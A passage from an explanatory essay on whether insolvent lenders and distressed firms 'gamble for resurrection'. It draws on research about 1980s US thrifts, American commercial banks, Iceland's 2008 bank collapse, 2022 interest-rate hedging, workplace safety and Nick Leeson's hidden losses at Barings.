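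The outcome in this example doesn't depend on chance, because the owners choose to bankrupt a thrift that starts out solvent. An investigator can look for signs of such looting in how a thrift handled its loans. A gambler wants the best loans he can get for the risk he is taking, so he checks the borrower and watches the building site. Every avoidable loss reduces what he will have if the gamble succeeds. A looter has no use for a loan after it has produced the income he needs to report, and he may prefer a dishonest developer, since a developer with a reputation to protect would not agree to the scheme.

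By this standard, Empire looks much more like looting. The owners of a $13 million thrift could not have needed $300 million of new loans to cover earlier losses, and paying strangers to pose as developers would not have helped them find projects that might succeed. Akerlof and Romer say the same of FCA, a California thrift that reached $34 billion of assets before it failed. By one account, it would lend to any developer willing to pay 20 percent interest plus fees, terms that the industry knew would attract doomed projects.

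Akerlof and Romer's argument is weaker for ordinary failures. They conclude that the owners cannot have been gambling because many thrifts did not keep proper loan records or even have borrowers fill out applications. But managers who had only made home loans, and whose thrifts were suddenly doubling in size, could also be expected to lend carelessly. In the FDIC account, most thrifts were not riddled with fraud, but few had managers who understood construction lending. Akerlof and Romer took most of their examples from legal proceedings, where honest incompetence seldom appears.

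An owner could also take dividends and gamble on risky loans at the same time. The dividends were safe, and the loans left in the thrift might still pay off. An owner's stake in an insolvent thrift is worth little, so almost any payout is worth more.

### Did insolvent thrifts take more risk?

If insolvency encouraged gambling, insolvent thrifts should have held riskier assets than healthy ones. Garcia compared them in September 1986. The table shows selected assets as a percentage of total assets. "Well capitalised" thrifts are those with net worth above 3 percent of assets.

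| | Insolvent, whole country | Well capitalised, whole country | Insolvent, Texas | Well capitalised, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage loans | 62.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| Loans to buy and develop land | 5.1 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| Direct investments, mainly property | 4.3 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 6.7 |

Insolvent thrifts held more than twice the usual share of land loans. They were also losing 5 percent of their assets a year, and 15.5 percent in Texas. This fits with gambling, but the land loans could just as well have caused the insolvencies, especially by late 1986, when Texas property was already in trouble. Location mattered more than solvency. A well-capitalised thrift in Texas had about three times as much of its money in land loans as the average insolvent thrift nationwide. In Louisiana, well-capitalised thrifts held more land loans than insolvent ones.

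Ownership gives a cleaner comparison because stock thrifts, owned by shareholders, and mutuals, owned by depositors, operated under largely the same regulations. Shareholders can gain from risk-shifting at the insurer's expense, but a mutual has no separate group of owners who could do so. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, add that managers of mutuals are hard to remove unless the thrift is failing, which gives them a strong reason to avoid failure.

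Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals from 1982 to 1988. Akerlof and Romer cite an earlier count by Esty, in which 26.8 percent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. The two groups could have differed in other ways, such as location, so Esty also looked at thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership. After converting, they put more money into risky assets and their profits became more variable. Location alone cannot explain these changes, because converting does not move a thrift to another state. But the people who chose to convert may have already planned to take more risk.

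In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts from 1983 to 1988 that had been similar beforehand. One converted to stock ownership and the other stayed mutual. The converted thrift adopted a riskier strategy only after converting, and it eventually failed. It nonetheless made large payouts to its controlling shareholders. Looters would have planned such payouts, but owners who were gambling could also have taken some money out along the way. Kroszner and Strahan found in 1996 that thrifts at or near insolvency commonly paid dividends instead of retaining their earnings, so this thrift was not unusual in making payouts.

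The difference between stock thrifts and mutuals persisted after the laws of the 1980s no longer applied. Balla and colleagues studied 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts during the housing bust of 2007 to 2013, when 11.5 percent of stock thrifts and 2.3 percent of mutuals failed. Part of the gap reflected differences in capital, lending and local conditions. With those held at their averages, the predicted failure rate was about 2.5 percent, and it would have been about 4.4 percent if every thrift had had shareholders. The effect of ownership may be larger than this, because stock thrifts had also raised their lending to builders faster during the boom, and the researchers treated that lending as a separate cause.

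These studies all measure the effect of having shareholders. A healthy stock thrift can also take more risk than a healthy mutual, so the studies are better evidence of risk-shifting in general than of gambling by insolvent thrifts.

### What happened when the rescues stopped

Until 1989, the FSLIC could sell a failed thrift, liquidate it, or give it financial help and let it continue. It chose the third option for nearly 70 percent of the thrifts that failed. That option reduced the value of the existing shares, but it was the only one that left the shareholders with anything. In February 1989, President Bush announced that a new agency would replace the FSLIC, and at first this agency had no power to keep a failed thrift going. Assisted rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to 3 in 1989 and then to none.

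Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022) used this change to test whether the hope of rescue had encouraged risk. Shareholders now stood to lose everything if their thrift failed, while insured depositors were as safe as before, so stock thrifts should have become more cautious and mutuals should have changed little. She measured how the growth of each type of asset, as a share of the balance sheet, changed at stock thrifts after the announcement, then subtracted the change at mutuals over the same period. The subtraction is meant to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally.

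Stock thrifts moved towards securities, which are relatively safe and easy to sell, and away from loans on apartment buildings. Sharma then estimated what they would have done if they had responded as mutuals did. They would have made $3.6 billion of business and apartment loans instead of $1.1 billion, and held almost no securities instead of $4.5 billion. (The introduction to the article gives the extra lending as $2.14 billion, somewhat less than these figures imply.)

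Shareholders therefore seem to have reacted to the loss of a safety net, as the option argument predicts. But the amounts are tiny in an industry with $1.25 trillion of assets. Construction and land lending, which had done the most damage, rose modestly at stock thrifts relative to mutuals, contrary to the prediction. Sharma notes that property lending was rising generally, but a general rise should not have affected the comparison unless it was larger at stock thrifts. Some of the new caution may also have come from the stricter capital requirements that Congress imposed in August 1989. Mutuals usually hold more capital because they have trouble raising it from outside, so the requirements probably constrained stock thrifts more.

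### Oil, property and bad luck

A Texas lender could have been solvent, honest and fairly careful in 1983 and still have failed after oil prices collapsed in 1986 and property prices in the oil states fell with them. The number of thrifts that were insolvent even under the lenient regulatory accounting rose from 71 at the end of 1984 to 225 two years later, an increase that the FDIC attributes largely to the south-western economy. Commercial banks in the region also suffered heavy losses, although their regulators had not been as lenient. Tax changes in 1981 had made commercial property more attractive to investors generally.

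But the thrifts had helped create the glut that ruined them. Akerlof and Romer compare Houston with Dallas–Fort Worth. In 1983, a fifth of the office space in both places was empty. Builders in Houston responded by cutting new construction from 29 million square feet that year to 3.5 million in 1985. In Dallas–Fort Worth, they built an estimated 20 million square feet in 1985 and another 14 million in 1986, when almost a third of the offices were vacant. Dallas depended less on oil, which may explain why its boom ended later, but not why builders kept going with so much space empty. Dallas was also the centre of the Texas thrift industry. Between 1982 and 1986, the assets of Texas thrifts grew by 99 percent and those of forty notorious ones by 299 percent, compared with 27 percent for the state's commercial banks.

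A few looters could have moved the whole market because honest developers use land prices to judge demand. In Akerlof and Romer's model, some developers study demand for themselves, and the rest assume that a high price means someone else has found good reason to pay it. If only one developer in ten does the research, looters push up the price of land ten times as much as they would if everyone did. The honest imitators then go bankrupt along with the looters' partners. The model fits what happened in Dallas, though the evidence comes from only two cities.

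### From $25 billion to $160 billion

The failures ultimately cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. The $160 billion total is not comparable to the $25 billion estimate for early 1983, so the difference between them does not measure the cost of letting insolvent thrifts gamble.

The lower figure assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. But in 1984, disposing of a failed thrift cost the FSLIC almost 15 percent of the thrift's assets, which would have come to about $33 billion for the 415. The higher figure includes indirect costs and the expense of rescuing thrifts when the FSLIC lacked cash. In 1988 it dealt with 222 thrifts and paid largely in promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which ended up costing more than cash would have.

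Part of the clean-up's cost was interest. Akerlof and Romer estimated that the clean-up would have cost $26.8 billion in 1982 dollars if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals after 1982. Adding interest at the Treasury bill rate brings this to nearly $60 billion by 1993, compared with an actual cost of $140 billion on the same basis. A second comparison gives a similar figure before interest. The FDIC insured savings banks that had held much the same mortgages as the thrifts and were in the same trouble. It restricted what they could do and dealt with them gradually, at a cost of about $7 billion. These banks were a quarter of the thrift industry's size, so the same approach might have cost about $28 billion for the thrifts.

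That leaves roughly $80 billion, in 1993 dollars, as the extra cost of how stock thrifts behaved. This includes losses from looting, gambling and incompetence, and also from bad luck if stock thrifts were concentrated where property prices fell most. Akerlof and Romer could estimate only the order of magnitude of the losses from looting. The thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud cost $54 billion to resolve, but that figure excludes Empire and others whose prosecutions came earlier, and it includes some losses that predated the fraud or were unrelated to it.

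## Do distressed banks and companies usually gamble?

Distressed banks and companies usually become more cautious, at least in the ways outsiders can measure. The best evidence comes from thousands of American commercial banks. On average, the weakest ones shrank, cut their dividends and raised new capital. Some banks and companies do gamble, mostly where lenders and supervisors cannot see or stop the risk. They often gamble by keeping an old bet, which is harder to spot than making a new one.

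### American commercial banks

*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) uses the quarterly reports that American commercial banks must file with regulators. It covers 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014, both of which include a banking crisis.

They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures at once. One was equity as a share of assets. The other was the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with the usual swings in its profits:

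Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ (standard deviation of return on assets)

Suppose a bank has equity of 5 percent of its assets and earns an average of 0.2 percent of assets a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percent. Its Z-score is 13, so its earnings would have to fall 13 standard deviations below average in one quarter to wipe out its equity. That score would still put it in the bottom tenth of banks in both 1985–1994, when the cut-off was 17.8, and 2005–2014, when it was 31.0.

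Between 3 and 4 percent of the quarterly reports met both conditions. The banks that filed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than similar banks to fail within three years. Among all banks, about 2 percent failed in that time. The banks that met both conditions were also losing about 7 percent of their equity every quarter. Such losses raise a bank's debt relative to its assets unless the bank acts to prevent it.

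On average, the distressed banks took those steps. The table shows how they changed over the following year compared with other banks.

| | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |

They also cut dividends by 25.5 percent in the earlier period and 30.5 percent in the later one. Their deposits fell by about 9 percent a year, and they offered savers slightly lower interest rates, whereas Empire and other Texas thrifts had offered higher rates. Outside the crisis years, their equity rose by about 0.8 percentage points as a share of assets, a large increase given that it averaged 4.3 percent in 1985–1994 and 5.7 percent in 2005–2014. In the crisis of 2009–2011, the equity of distressed banks that received no government capital rose by only about 0.3 points.

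The addition of new capital is the hardest of these findings to reconcile with gambling. Putting money into a nearly insolvent firm mostly benefits its creditors, so an owner who hoped to profit at their expense would not do it. Most of the new money came from parent companies, which may have had other banks to protect.

The banks' assets also seem to have become safer. In 1985–1994 the average distressed bank's Z-score more than doubled within a year, and its earnings became steadier. Part of this improvement may be automatic, because one terrible quarter makes earnings look volatile until it drops out of the calculation a year later. The same problem could affect the balance-sheet figures, so Ben-David and colleagues compared each bank in the later period with its own average over the previous five years, and the retreat from risk looked even larger.

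### What the average can hide

The study leaves out savings and loans, which accounted for most of the famous cases of gambling in the 1980s. Commercial banks could have been cutting their deposit rates while insolvent savings and loans were raising theirs.

Many of the distressed banks were also some way from insolvency. Banks counted as distressed if their equity was below 6.03 percent of assets in 1985–1994 or 7.65 percent in 2005–2014, and most of them survived, so most of their owners still had something to lose. Few banks stay for long at or below zero equity, where the temptation to gamble is strongest, unless regulators let them. Book equity can also overstate a bank's financial health. When Ben-David and colleagues instead measured the equity of publicly traded banks by its stock-market value, the estimated rise in capital was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. However,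 that measure is also imperfect because it classifies a large share of all banks as distressed during a crisis.

Lending can also fall on average even if a few distressed banks are gambling. Suppose nine in ten shrink their lending by 12 percent and the tenth expands by 20 percent. Lending then falls by 8.8 percent on average, almost exactly what the study found for 1985–1994, but the tenth bank might still cost the deposit insurer more than the other nine together. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks probably do take more risk, and claim only that this does not describe the typical one well.

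A comparison made a year later would miss banks that gambled and failed within a few months. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when far fewer banks had time to disappear, and got similar results. They also found that most banks that later failed had shrunk even faster than the survivors and stopped paying dividends. These banks became more indebted because losses consumed their equity and most didn't raise more. One hint of the older pattern was that, in 1985–1994, banks that went on to fail paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks.

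Distressed banks could also have reduced their reported risks while adding unreported ones. Ben-David and colleagues think this unlikely, because the hidden risks would have to escape several measures and go unnoticed by the bank's business partners, who might otherwise refuse to deal with it. They also found that loans to executives, a common way for insiders to take risks with a bank's money, declined. But insured depositors have little reason to look for hidden risks, and sophisticated lenders can miss them.

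### The 1991 law on early closure

Supervisors may have forced some of the retreat. In 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, largely because legislators believed gambling by insolvent thrifts had worsened the savings and loan crisis. The law requires regulators to act while a bank still has some capital, a policy called prompt corrective action. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital. It cannot pay dividends or take deposits through brokers, who had moved savings in bulk to thrifts like Empire. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets, regulators must generally take it over within 90 days.

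The 2 percent rule is meant to prevent the gamble by having regulators close a bank while its assets still exceed its debts, before its owners have nothing left to lose. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Bank Board could not act until a thrift was insolvent under lenient accounting rules. Early closure depends on honest accounts, because a bank that reports equity of 5 percent when the true figure is minus 5 percent will not trigger the rule.

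Distressed banks were already rebuilding their capital before 1991, so the law cannot explain the whole pattern. For a few years after 1991, they rebuilt it more than 50 percent faster, relative to healthy banks, than before. This extra effect had disappeared by 2005, and Ben-David and colleagues could not explain why. The results barely changed when they excluded every bank that the law was already restricting.

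This last test does not rule out the influence of supervisors. A banker who fears the restrictions will try to raise capital before they apply, and if he succeeds, his bank stays in the sample. Examiners can also press a bank to cut its dividend without issuing a formal order. So the study measures how distressed banks behave under fairly close supervision, not how the same bankers would behave without it.

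### Iceland before the crash

Iceland's three main banks, Landsbanki, Glitnir and Kaupthing, collapsed within three days in October 2008. The banking system had grown from the size of the country's annual output in 1998 to nine times that size, according to Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson (2017), in *The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland*. When international lenders became alarmed in August 2007, the banks had trouble borrowing. Baldursson and Portes (2013), in *Gambling for Resurrection in Iceland*, argue that the banks should have shrunk and built up their reserves of foreign currency. The banks expanded instead, using high interest rates to attract deposits from savers abroad.

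Much of what we know about the banks' last year comes from a parliamentary commission that could demand documents from anyone. It found that the banks had been lending people money to buy the banks' own shares. These loans grew from 12 percent of the banks' capital at the end of 2006 to 26 percent in mid-2008. Kaupthing often accepted the shares as the only security. This was an extreme bet on its own survival, because if the bank did badly, the borrower would default just as the security became worthless.

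Kaupthing also bought its own shares on the stock exchange. In its last four months it made more than 60 percent of all purchases. The law required it to disclose a holding of 5 percent, so it kept selling shares to private buyers, often lending them the money. In September 2008 Kaupthing announced that a Qatari investor had bought about 5 percent of its shares, and confidence briefly improved. As Baldursson and Portes explain, the market did not know that Kaupthing had financed the purchase or that the investor bore no risk. Four of its former top bankers later received prison sentences over the deal.

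The banks' owners borrowed heavily as well. The holding company Baugur became Glitnir's controlling shareholder in 2007. Glitnir's loans to Baugur and related companies equaled about 40 percent of the bank's capital by September that year and 85 percent by March 2008. The legal limit for one group of connected borrowers was 25 percent. The commission treated two companies as connected if one owned at least a fifth of the other, but the regulator had let the banks write narrower definitions. If a connection required half the shares, Glitnir's lending to the group at the end of 2007 would have been 24 percent of its capital.

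Some of this lending looks more like looting than gambling. From January 2008, Kaupthing lent another €1 billion to companies linked to Robert Tchenguiz, a British businessman on the board of Kaupthing's largest shareholder, while other lenders were protecting themselves against him. Kaupthing charged 2.75 percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to each other, much less than it would have had to pay to borrow money. A bank that hoped to profit from a risky loan would have charged more. But if the owners' companies had collapsed, they might have lowered the bank's share price and exposed its other bad loans, so lending to them also gave the bank more time. The two motives are hard to separate when a bank's owners are also its borrowers.

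Baldursson and Portes consider whether the owners could tolerate risk simply because they were rich and had spread their wealth over many investments. They think this may help explain the years of rapid growth before 2007, but not the final year. The owners' bank shares probably made up much of their wealth, although there are no complete figures.

Baldursson and Portes think the banks might well have survived if they had changed course in the summer of 2007. Their owners might not have, because they had borrowed so much. The owners were therefore closer to ruin than the banks, which still looked healthy. Even after subtracting the loans for their own shares, the three banks together reported more than the minimum capital until the end, and all three passed an official stress test in August 2008. A study that identified distressed banks by their reported capital could easily have classed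 them as sound.

Baldursson and Portes had made this mistake themselves. In 2007 they wrote a report that praised the banks' expansion abroad as a remarkable success. Iceland's Chamber of Commerce paid Portes for his work on it. They later admitted that the report was wrong in important respects. If two specialists could not find the risks in audited accounts, a bank's trading partners might not find them either.

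### Lending to failing borrowers

A bank can gamble without taking on new customers by continuing to lend to a borrower who cannot repay. The bank avoids recording a loss and keeps a small chance that the borrower will recover.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95. Its assets include a loan of 10 to a failing company. If the bank demanded repayment now, it would recover only 4, which would reduce its assets to 94 and make it insolvent. The bank could instead lend the company another 1 to keep it going. The company would then have a one-in-five chance of recovering and repaying the full 11. Otherwise, the bank would eventually get back only 2.

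| | Demand repayment | Lend 1 more: company recovers (0.2) | Lend 1 more: company fails (0.8) | Average if it lends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 94 | 100 | 91 | 92.8 |
| Creditors get | 94 | 95 | 91 | 91.8 |
| Owners get | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The extra loan reduces the bank's assets by 1.2 on average, but it gives the owners 1 instead of nothing. Lending it is a gamble for resurrection, even though the bank appears only to be patient with an old customer. If the new money covers the interest due, the loan can look healthy in the accounts, as the thrifts' construction loans did.

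Continuing to lend to a struggling company is often sensible, because the company may be worth more open than closed. A bank with plenty of capital might do the same. The test for gambling is whether the bank would still make the loan if it had enough capital to recognize the loss.

In Iceland, Landsbanki made growing use of loans that borrowers repay in one lump at the end, so they have no instalments to miss. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that banks in their last year renewed these loans for longer and longer periods. Baldursson and Portes interpret the renewals as a way to keep reported defaults low.

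Much of the evidence on American banks could miss this kind of gambling. In 1985–1994 the share of loans that borrowers were repaying on time rose at distressed banks. The banks may have been lending more carefully, or they may have been lending bad borrowers the money to keep up their payments. The fall in total lending does not show which, because a bank can turn away sound new customers while continuing to lend to its worst existing ones. The dividend cuts and the new capital are much harder to explain as gambling of this kind.

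Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. According to a summary by Ben-David and colleagues, about a third of the banks recovered, and these were the ones that cut credit to their riskiest borrowers. Refusing to gamble may have saved them, or they may have had enough capital to accept the losses, which made it easier both to refuse and to recover.

### Interest rates in 2022

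When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022, banks had another chance to gamble quietly by removing their protection against further rises. Higher rates reduce the value of bonds and fixed-rate loans, as they did with the thrifts' mortgages forty years earlier. A bank can protect itself with an interest-rate swap, a contract in which it pays a fixed rate and receives the market rate. If market rates rise, the swap gains value, helping to offset the losses on the bonds.

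Few banks had much protection to begin with. In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that only 290 of 1,271 banks used such swaps at the end of 2021, and that these covered about 6 percent of the assets in the banking system. Going without protection at that point was not gambling for resurrection, because the losses had not yet happened and the banks did not need saving.

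Some banks then behaved more suspiciously. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12 percent of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4 percent a year later. This increased the duration of its assets from 3.7 to 5.6 years, so a further rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their value by about 5.6 percent instead of 3.7 percent. The bank would have kept the gain if rates had fallen, but they kept rising, and most of the further loss threatened its creditors and the deposit insurer.

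The bank was close to insolvency at the time. By the third quarter of 2022 it had $16 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, equal to its entire core capital. Other banks behaved similarly on a smaller scale. More than a quarter of the publicly traded banks that reported hedges reduced them in 2022, and the reductions tended to be larger at banks with little capital, many uninsured deposits or many long-term bonds.

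These facts fit the theory well, but they don't show why the managers sold. The swaps had become valuable, so selling them raised cash or reported profits. A manager who expected rates to fall would also have sold them, even at a strong bank. The researchers themselves have become cautious. In 2023 Jiang and three co-authors put "Gambling for Resurrection" in a paper's title, followed by a question mark. That paper was later absorbed into a work with a different title, and in its June 2025 revision the researchers "speculate" that some vulnerable banks gambled.

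Granja and colleagues' stronger finding is that banks concealed losses. In 2021 and 2022, American banks reclassified nearly $1 trillion of bonds as ones they would hold to maturity, which let them leave later price falls off their balance sheets. Granja and colleagues estimate that this let the banks avoid recording about $175 billion of losses. Weak banks were more likely to reclassify bonds, although JPMorgan Chase, which was not desperate, accounted for almost half of the 2021 total. Reclassifying bonds gives a weak bank more time for its existing bets to pay off, though it is not itself a bet. Fragile banks reclassified less when a national regulator supervised them than when a state agency shared the supervision, which suggests that strict enforcement can help.

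Stock thrifts failed more often than mutual thrifts in the housing bust of 2007–2013. A heavy concentration of construction and land loans predicted failure, while a concentration of home mortgages did not. But the extra risk that Balla and colleagues measured built up in the boom of 2001–2006, when few thrifts were in trouble, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about what lenders do once they are desperate.

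### Companies outside banking

Ordinary companies usually have no deposit insurance, and their lenders are more likely to monitor them. They also tend to have less debt relative to their assets than banks do. Debts averaged 52 percent of assets at the oil and gas companies Erik Gilje studied, compared with over 90 percent at American banks.

Oil and gas companies are useful for this question because they must report how much they spend on exploratory wells, which look for new deposits, and on development wells, which extract oil or gas from known ones. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) covers 184 of these companies. Of the 12,574 exploratory wells they drilled, 26.4 percent were unsuccessful, compared with only 4.3 percent of their 88,277 development wells. A company that wanted to gamble could shift its spending towards exploration.

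The companies took less risk when they were in distress. Those in the most indebted quarter of the sample reduced the exploratory share of their investment by 21.6 percent relative to the average. Companies also cut back on exploration in the years before they filed for bankruptcy. Since cautious companies might choose different levels of debt from bold ones, Gilje also looked at 1998 and 2008, when falling energy prices suddenly made some companies much more indebted relative to their value. He compared changes in their drilling with changes at less affected companies, and again found that distress reduced risk.

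The reduction was largest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict financial covenants. These covenants covered financial measures and did not forbid exploration, but a company that broke a covenant would have to negotiate with its bank. This seems to have been enough to discourage gambling.

However, an oil company can take risks other than exploration. It can stop selling its future output at fixed prices and hope that the oil price rises. A company with debts due next spring may also cut exploration because a discovery can take years to produce any cash, rather than out of caution.

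Company pension funds offer another test. If an American company goes bankrupt with too little in its pension fund, a federal insurer pays most of the promised pensions. A failing company could therefore put the fund into shares and leave the insurer with the losses. Joshua Rauh's *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009) found that companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pensions instead held more of the fund in safe assets such as cash and government debt. One reason may be that a company must make up a shortfall while it survives, so a bad year for the fund could itself bankrupt the company.

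Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, reached the opposite conclusion from 40 years of data on when companies invest. A healthy company considering a new factory has a good reason to wait when the future is unusually uncertain, because it can build later, when it knows more. The owners of a distressed company may prefer to build during the uncertainty, because a wider range of possible outcomes benefits them. Eisdorfer found that greater volatility increased investment by distressed companies, and that their investments created less value when uncertainty was high.

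The second result makes the first more convincing. If these companies had invested more because turbulent times gave them unusually good opportunities, they should not have earned less from them. Poor management could explain low returns, but it less easily explains why returns are worse in uncertain periods. Eisdorfer's and Gilje's findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a distressed company might invest more when markets are volatile and still choose the safer of two projects.

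Hurricanes provide a cleaner experiment, because managers do not choose where they strike. Shantanu Banerjee and his co-authors used them in *In the Path of the Storm* to see what happens when a company's risk of failure suddenly rises. They compared companies that a hurricane had hit with companies it had missed, and then compared this difference between distressed and healthy firms. Moderately distressed companies moved towards riskier lines of business, which hurt their creditors, and these companies failed unusually often afterwards. The most distressed companies, if anything, moved towards safer lines.

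The option argument alone would not predict this, since the owners closest to ruin should have the most to gain from risk. *In the Path of the Storm*, by Banerjee and his co-authors, draws a likely explanation from records of broken covenants. It concludes that creditors had gained enough control over the most distressed companies to prevent them from gambling. Moderately distressed companies had a reason to take risks and were still free to do so.

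### Safety and quality

A company that is cutting its financial risks may be increasing the risks to everyone else by skimping on inspections, spare parts and training. These cost money now, while an accident may never happen. Skimping is the reverse of buying a lottery ticket, because it brings a small, certain saving and a slight chance of disaster.

Suppose a company needs 2 in cash this month to survive, and will be worth 20 to its owners if it does. It can save 2 by skipping an inspection, but this creates a one percent chance of an accident that causes 500 in damage. The expected damage is 5, more than twice the saving. The owners will still want to skip the inspection, because it gives them a 99 percent chance of keeping the 20 they would otherwise certainly lose. If the accident happens, the company can pay for only a fraction of the harm. The bet usually succeeds, so an accident-free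 record does not show that the company was careful.

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. But accidents can also reduce profits, and bad management may cause both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that low profits lead airlines to take more risks.

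Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that workplace injuries increased with a company's debts and after its cash flow fell, and decreased after its cash flow improved. Managers who did not care about safety would have had no reason to spend extra cash on it, so the decrease suggests that many of these companies were short of money rather than gambling for a big win.

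Phillips and Sertsios studied lost baggage and late flights in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013). Airlines' service got worse when they were in financial distress but was better once they had entered bankruptcy. A US airline can keep flying in bankruptcy while a court stops its creditors from collecting. This relieves the immediate shortage of cash, which may be why the airlines could afford better service. These findings may not extend to safety, though, because an airline might cut spending on baggage handling without cutting spending on preventing crashes.

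These results are consistent with the caution observed by Gilje and by Ben-David and colleagues. A company that cancels a doubtful project and lays off some of its maintenance staff becomes safer for its lenders but may become more dangerous for its workers and customers.

### When distress leads to gambling

The studies that found gambling differ most clearly from those that didn't in whether someone who would bear the loss could take control in time. Banks monitored many of Gilje's oil companies through strict covenants, and creditors had gained power over the most distressed companies in the hurricane study. Supervisors could restrict or close American commercial banks. In contrast, the Bank Board kept insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s, and Iceland's regulator let banks decide which borrowers were connected. Owners in Texas and owners of the hurricane-struck companies had similar incentives,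 but only the Texans were free to act on them. This could explain why severe distress went with more risk in Texas and less in the hurricane study.

Controls do little to limit hidden risks. Regulators can easily spot a bank that doubles in size or pays far more than its competitors for deposits. Renewed loans to bad borrowers, unhedged bonds and secretly financed shares are much harder to detect, and they recur in the cases that look like gambling. Most statistical studies rely on reported figures, so they probably underestimate such behaviour, but nobody knows by how much.

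Whether a distressed bank gambles also depends on how much its decision-makers still have to lose. Most distressed banks in the American study were solvent and survived, so their owners had future profits to protect and their managers had careers to protect. Iceland's bank owners had borrowed so heavily that they could be ruined even if their banks survived. The banks' capital ratios would not have shown this, because the debts were the owners' own.

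Finally, creditors restrain only the risks that could cost them money. A lender with a covenant may stop an oil company from drilling at a doubtful site but not object when it postpones repairs, especially if the savings help repay the loan. Workers, passengers and neighbours have no covenants, so their protection depends on safety regulators, on the company's wish to keep its customers, and on whether it will still be able to pay damages after an accident.

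## Why do rogue traders double down?

There are two explanations of why rogue traders, who make large bets without permission and hide the results, raise their stakes after losing. The first is that a trader hiding a large loss is in much the same position as the owner of an insolvent bank. If his employer finds the loss, he will lose his job and may go to prison, so a bigger loss would leave him little worse off, while winning the money back would save him. The second is loss-chasing, an attempt to get back to even that people can make even when they have nothing to hide and are betting their own money. Good evidence supports both explanations, but no single famous case can distinguish between them.

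### Nick Leeson and account 88888

The best-documented rogue trader is Nick Leeson, who bankrupted Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, in February 1995. He ran its futures business in Singapore, which began trading on 1 July 1992. A futures contract fixes the price of something for later delivery, and Leeson mostly traded contracts on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices. His official business carried little risk, because it involved buying Nikkei futures in Singapore or Osaka, wherever they were cheaper, and selling the same amount in the other city.

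On 3 July Leeson opened account 88888, nominally to record small trading errors. Within days he told staff to change the software so that the account no longer appeared in reports of market activity, according to Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling* (2001). The official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), later compared the profits he reported with his actual results. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reprints the figures, in millions of pounds.

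| | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | 21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | 185 | 208 |
| January–February 1995 | 18.6 | 619 | 827 |

The yearly totals don't show some of Leeson's recoveries. Brown and Steenbeek note that he always won back his losses until October 1993. In his memoir, Leeson describes turning a £6 million loss into a profit in July 1993 by adding to his position and waiting. That success may have encouraged him to try the same thing later with far more money.

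Besides making bad bets, Leeson drained account 88888 by trading with himself on behalf of Barings and then falsifying the prices. On 23 January 1995, for example, he moved 3,000 contracts from an official account to account 88888 at 17,810 on the exchange floor, but the books showed 18,815. This gave the official account a false profit of ¥1.5 billion and account 88888 a matching loss. Account 88888 would therefore have lost money even if all his bets had broken even. The false profits built his reputation. His superiors thought he had made them $46 million in 1994, and proposed a bonus of $720,000.

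Leeson also used the account to sell options, which his employer never allowed. He usually sold them in pairs known as straddles, which give the buyer the right to buy and the right to sell at the same price. The seller collects a fee at once and keeps all of it if the index, in this case the Nikkei, ends at that price. If the index moves far in either direction, the seller can lose many times the fee. Leeson sold 70,892 options, nearly half in November and December 1994, and he needed the Nikkei to stay roughly between 19,000 and 20,000.

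### After the Kobe earthquake

An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, when the Nikkei stood at 19,350. By that Friday the index had slipped to 18,950, and Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts that day, each of which would gain ¥500 for every point the index rose and lose the same amount for every point it fell. On Monday the index fell by 1,000 points, and those contracts lost about ¥5.4 billion.

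Leeson held 27,158 Nikkei futures contracts by 27 January and 60,846 by 22 February, when another fall of 1,000 points in the index would have cost about ¥30 billion. *Not Just One Man* points out that he can't have been hedging his options, because he was buying futures and would have had to sell them to protect the options from a falling market. He may have thought investors had overreacted to the earthquake, or hoped his own buying would push the index back up.

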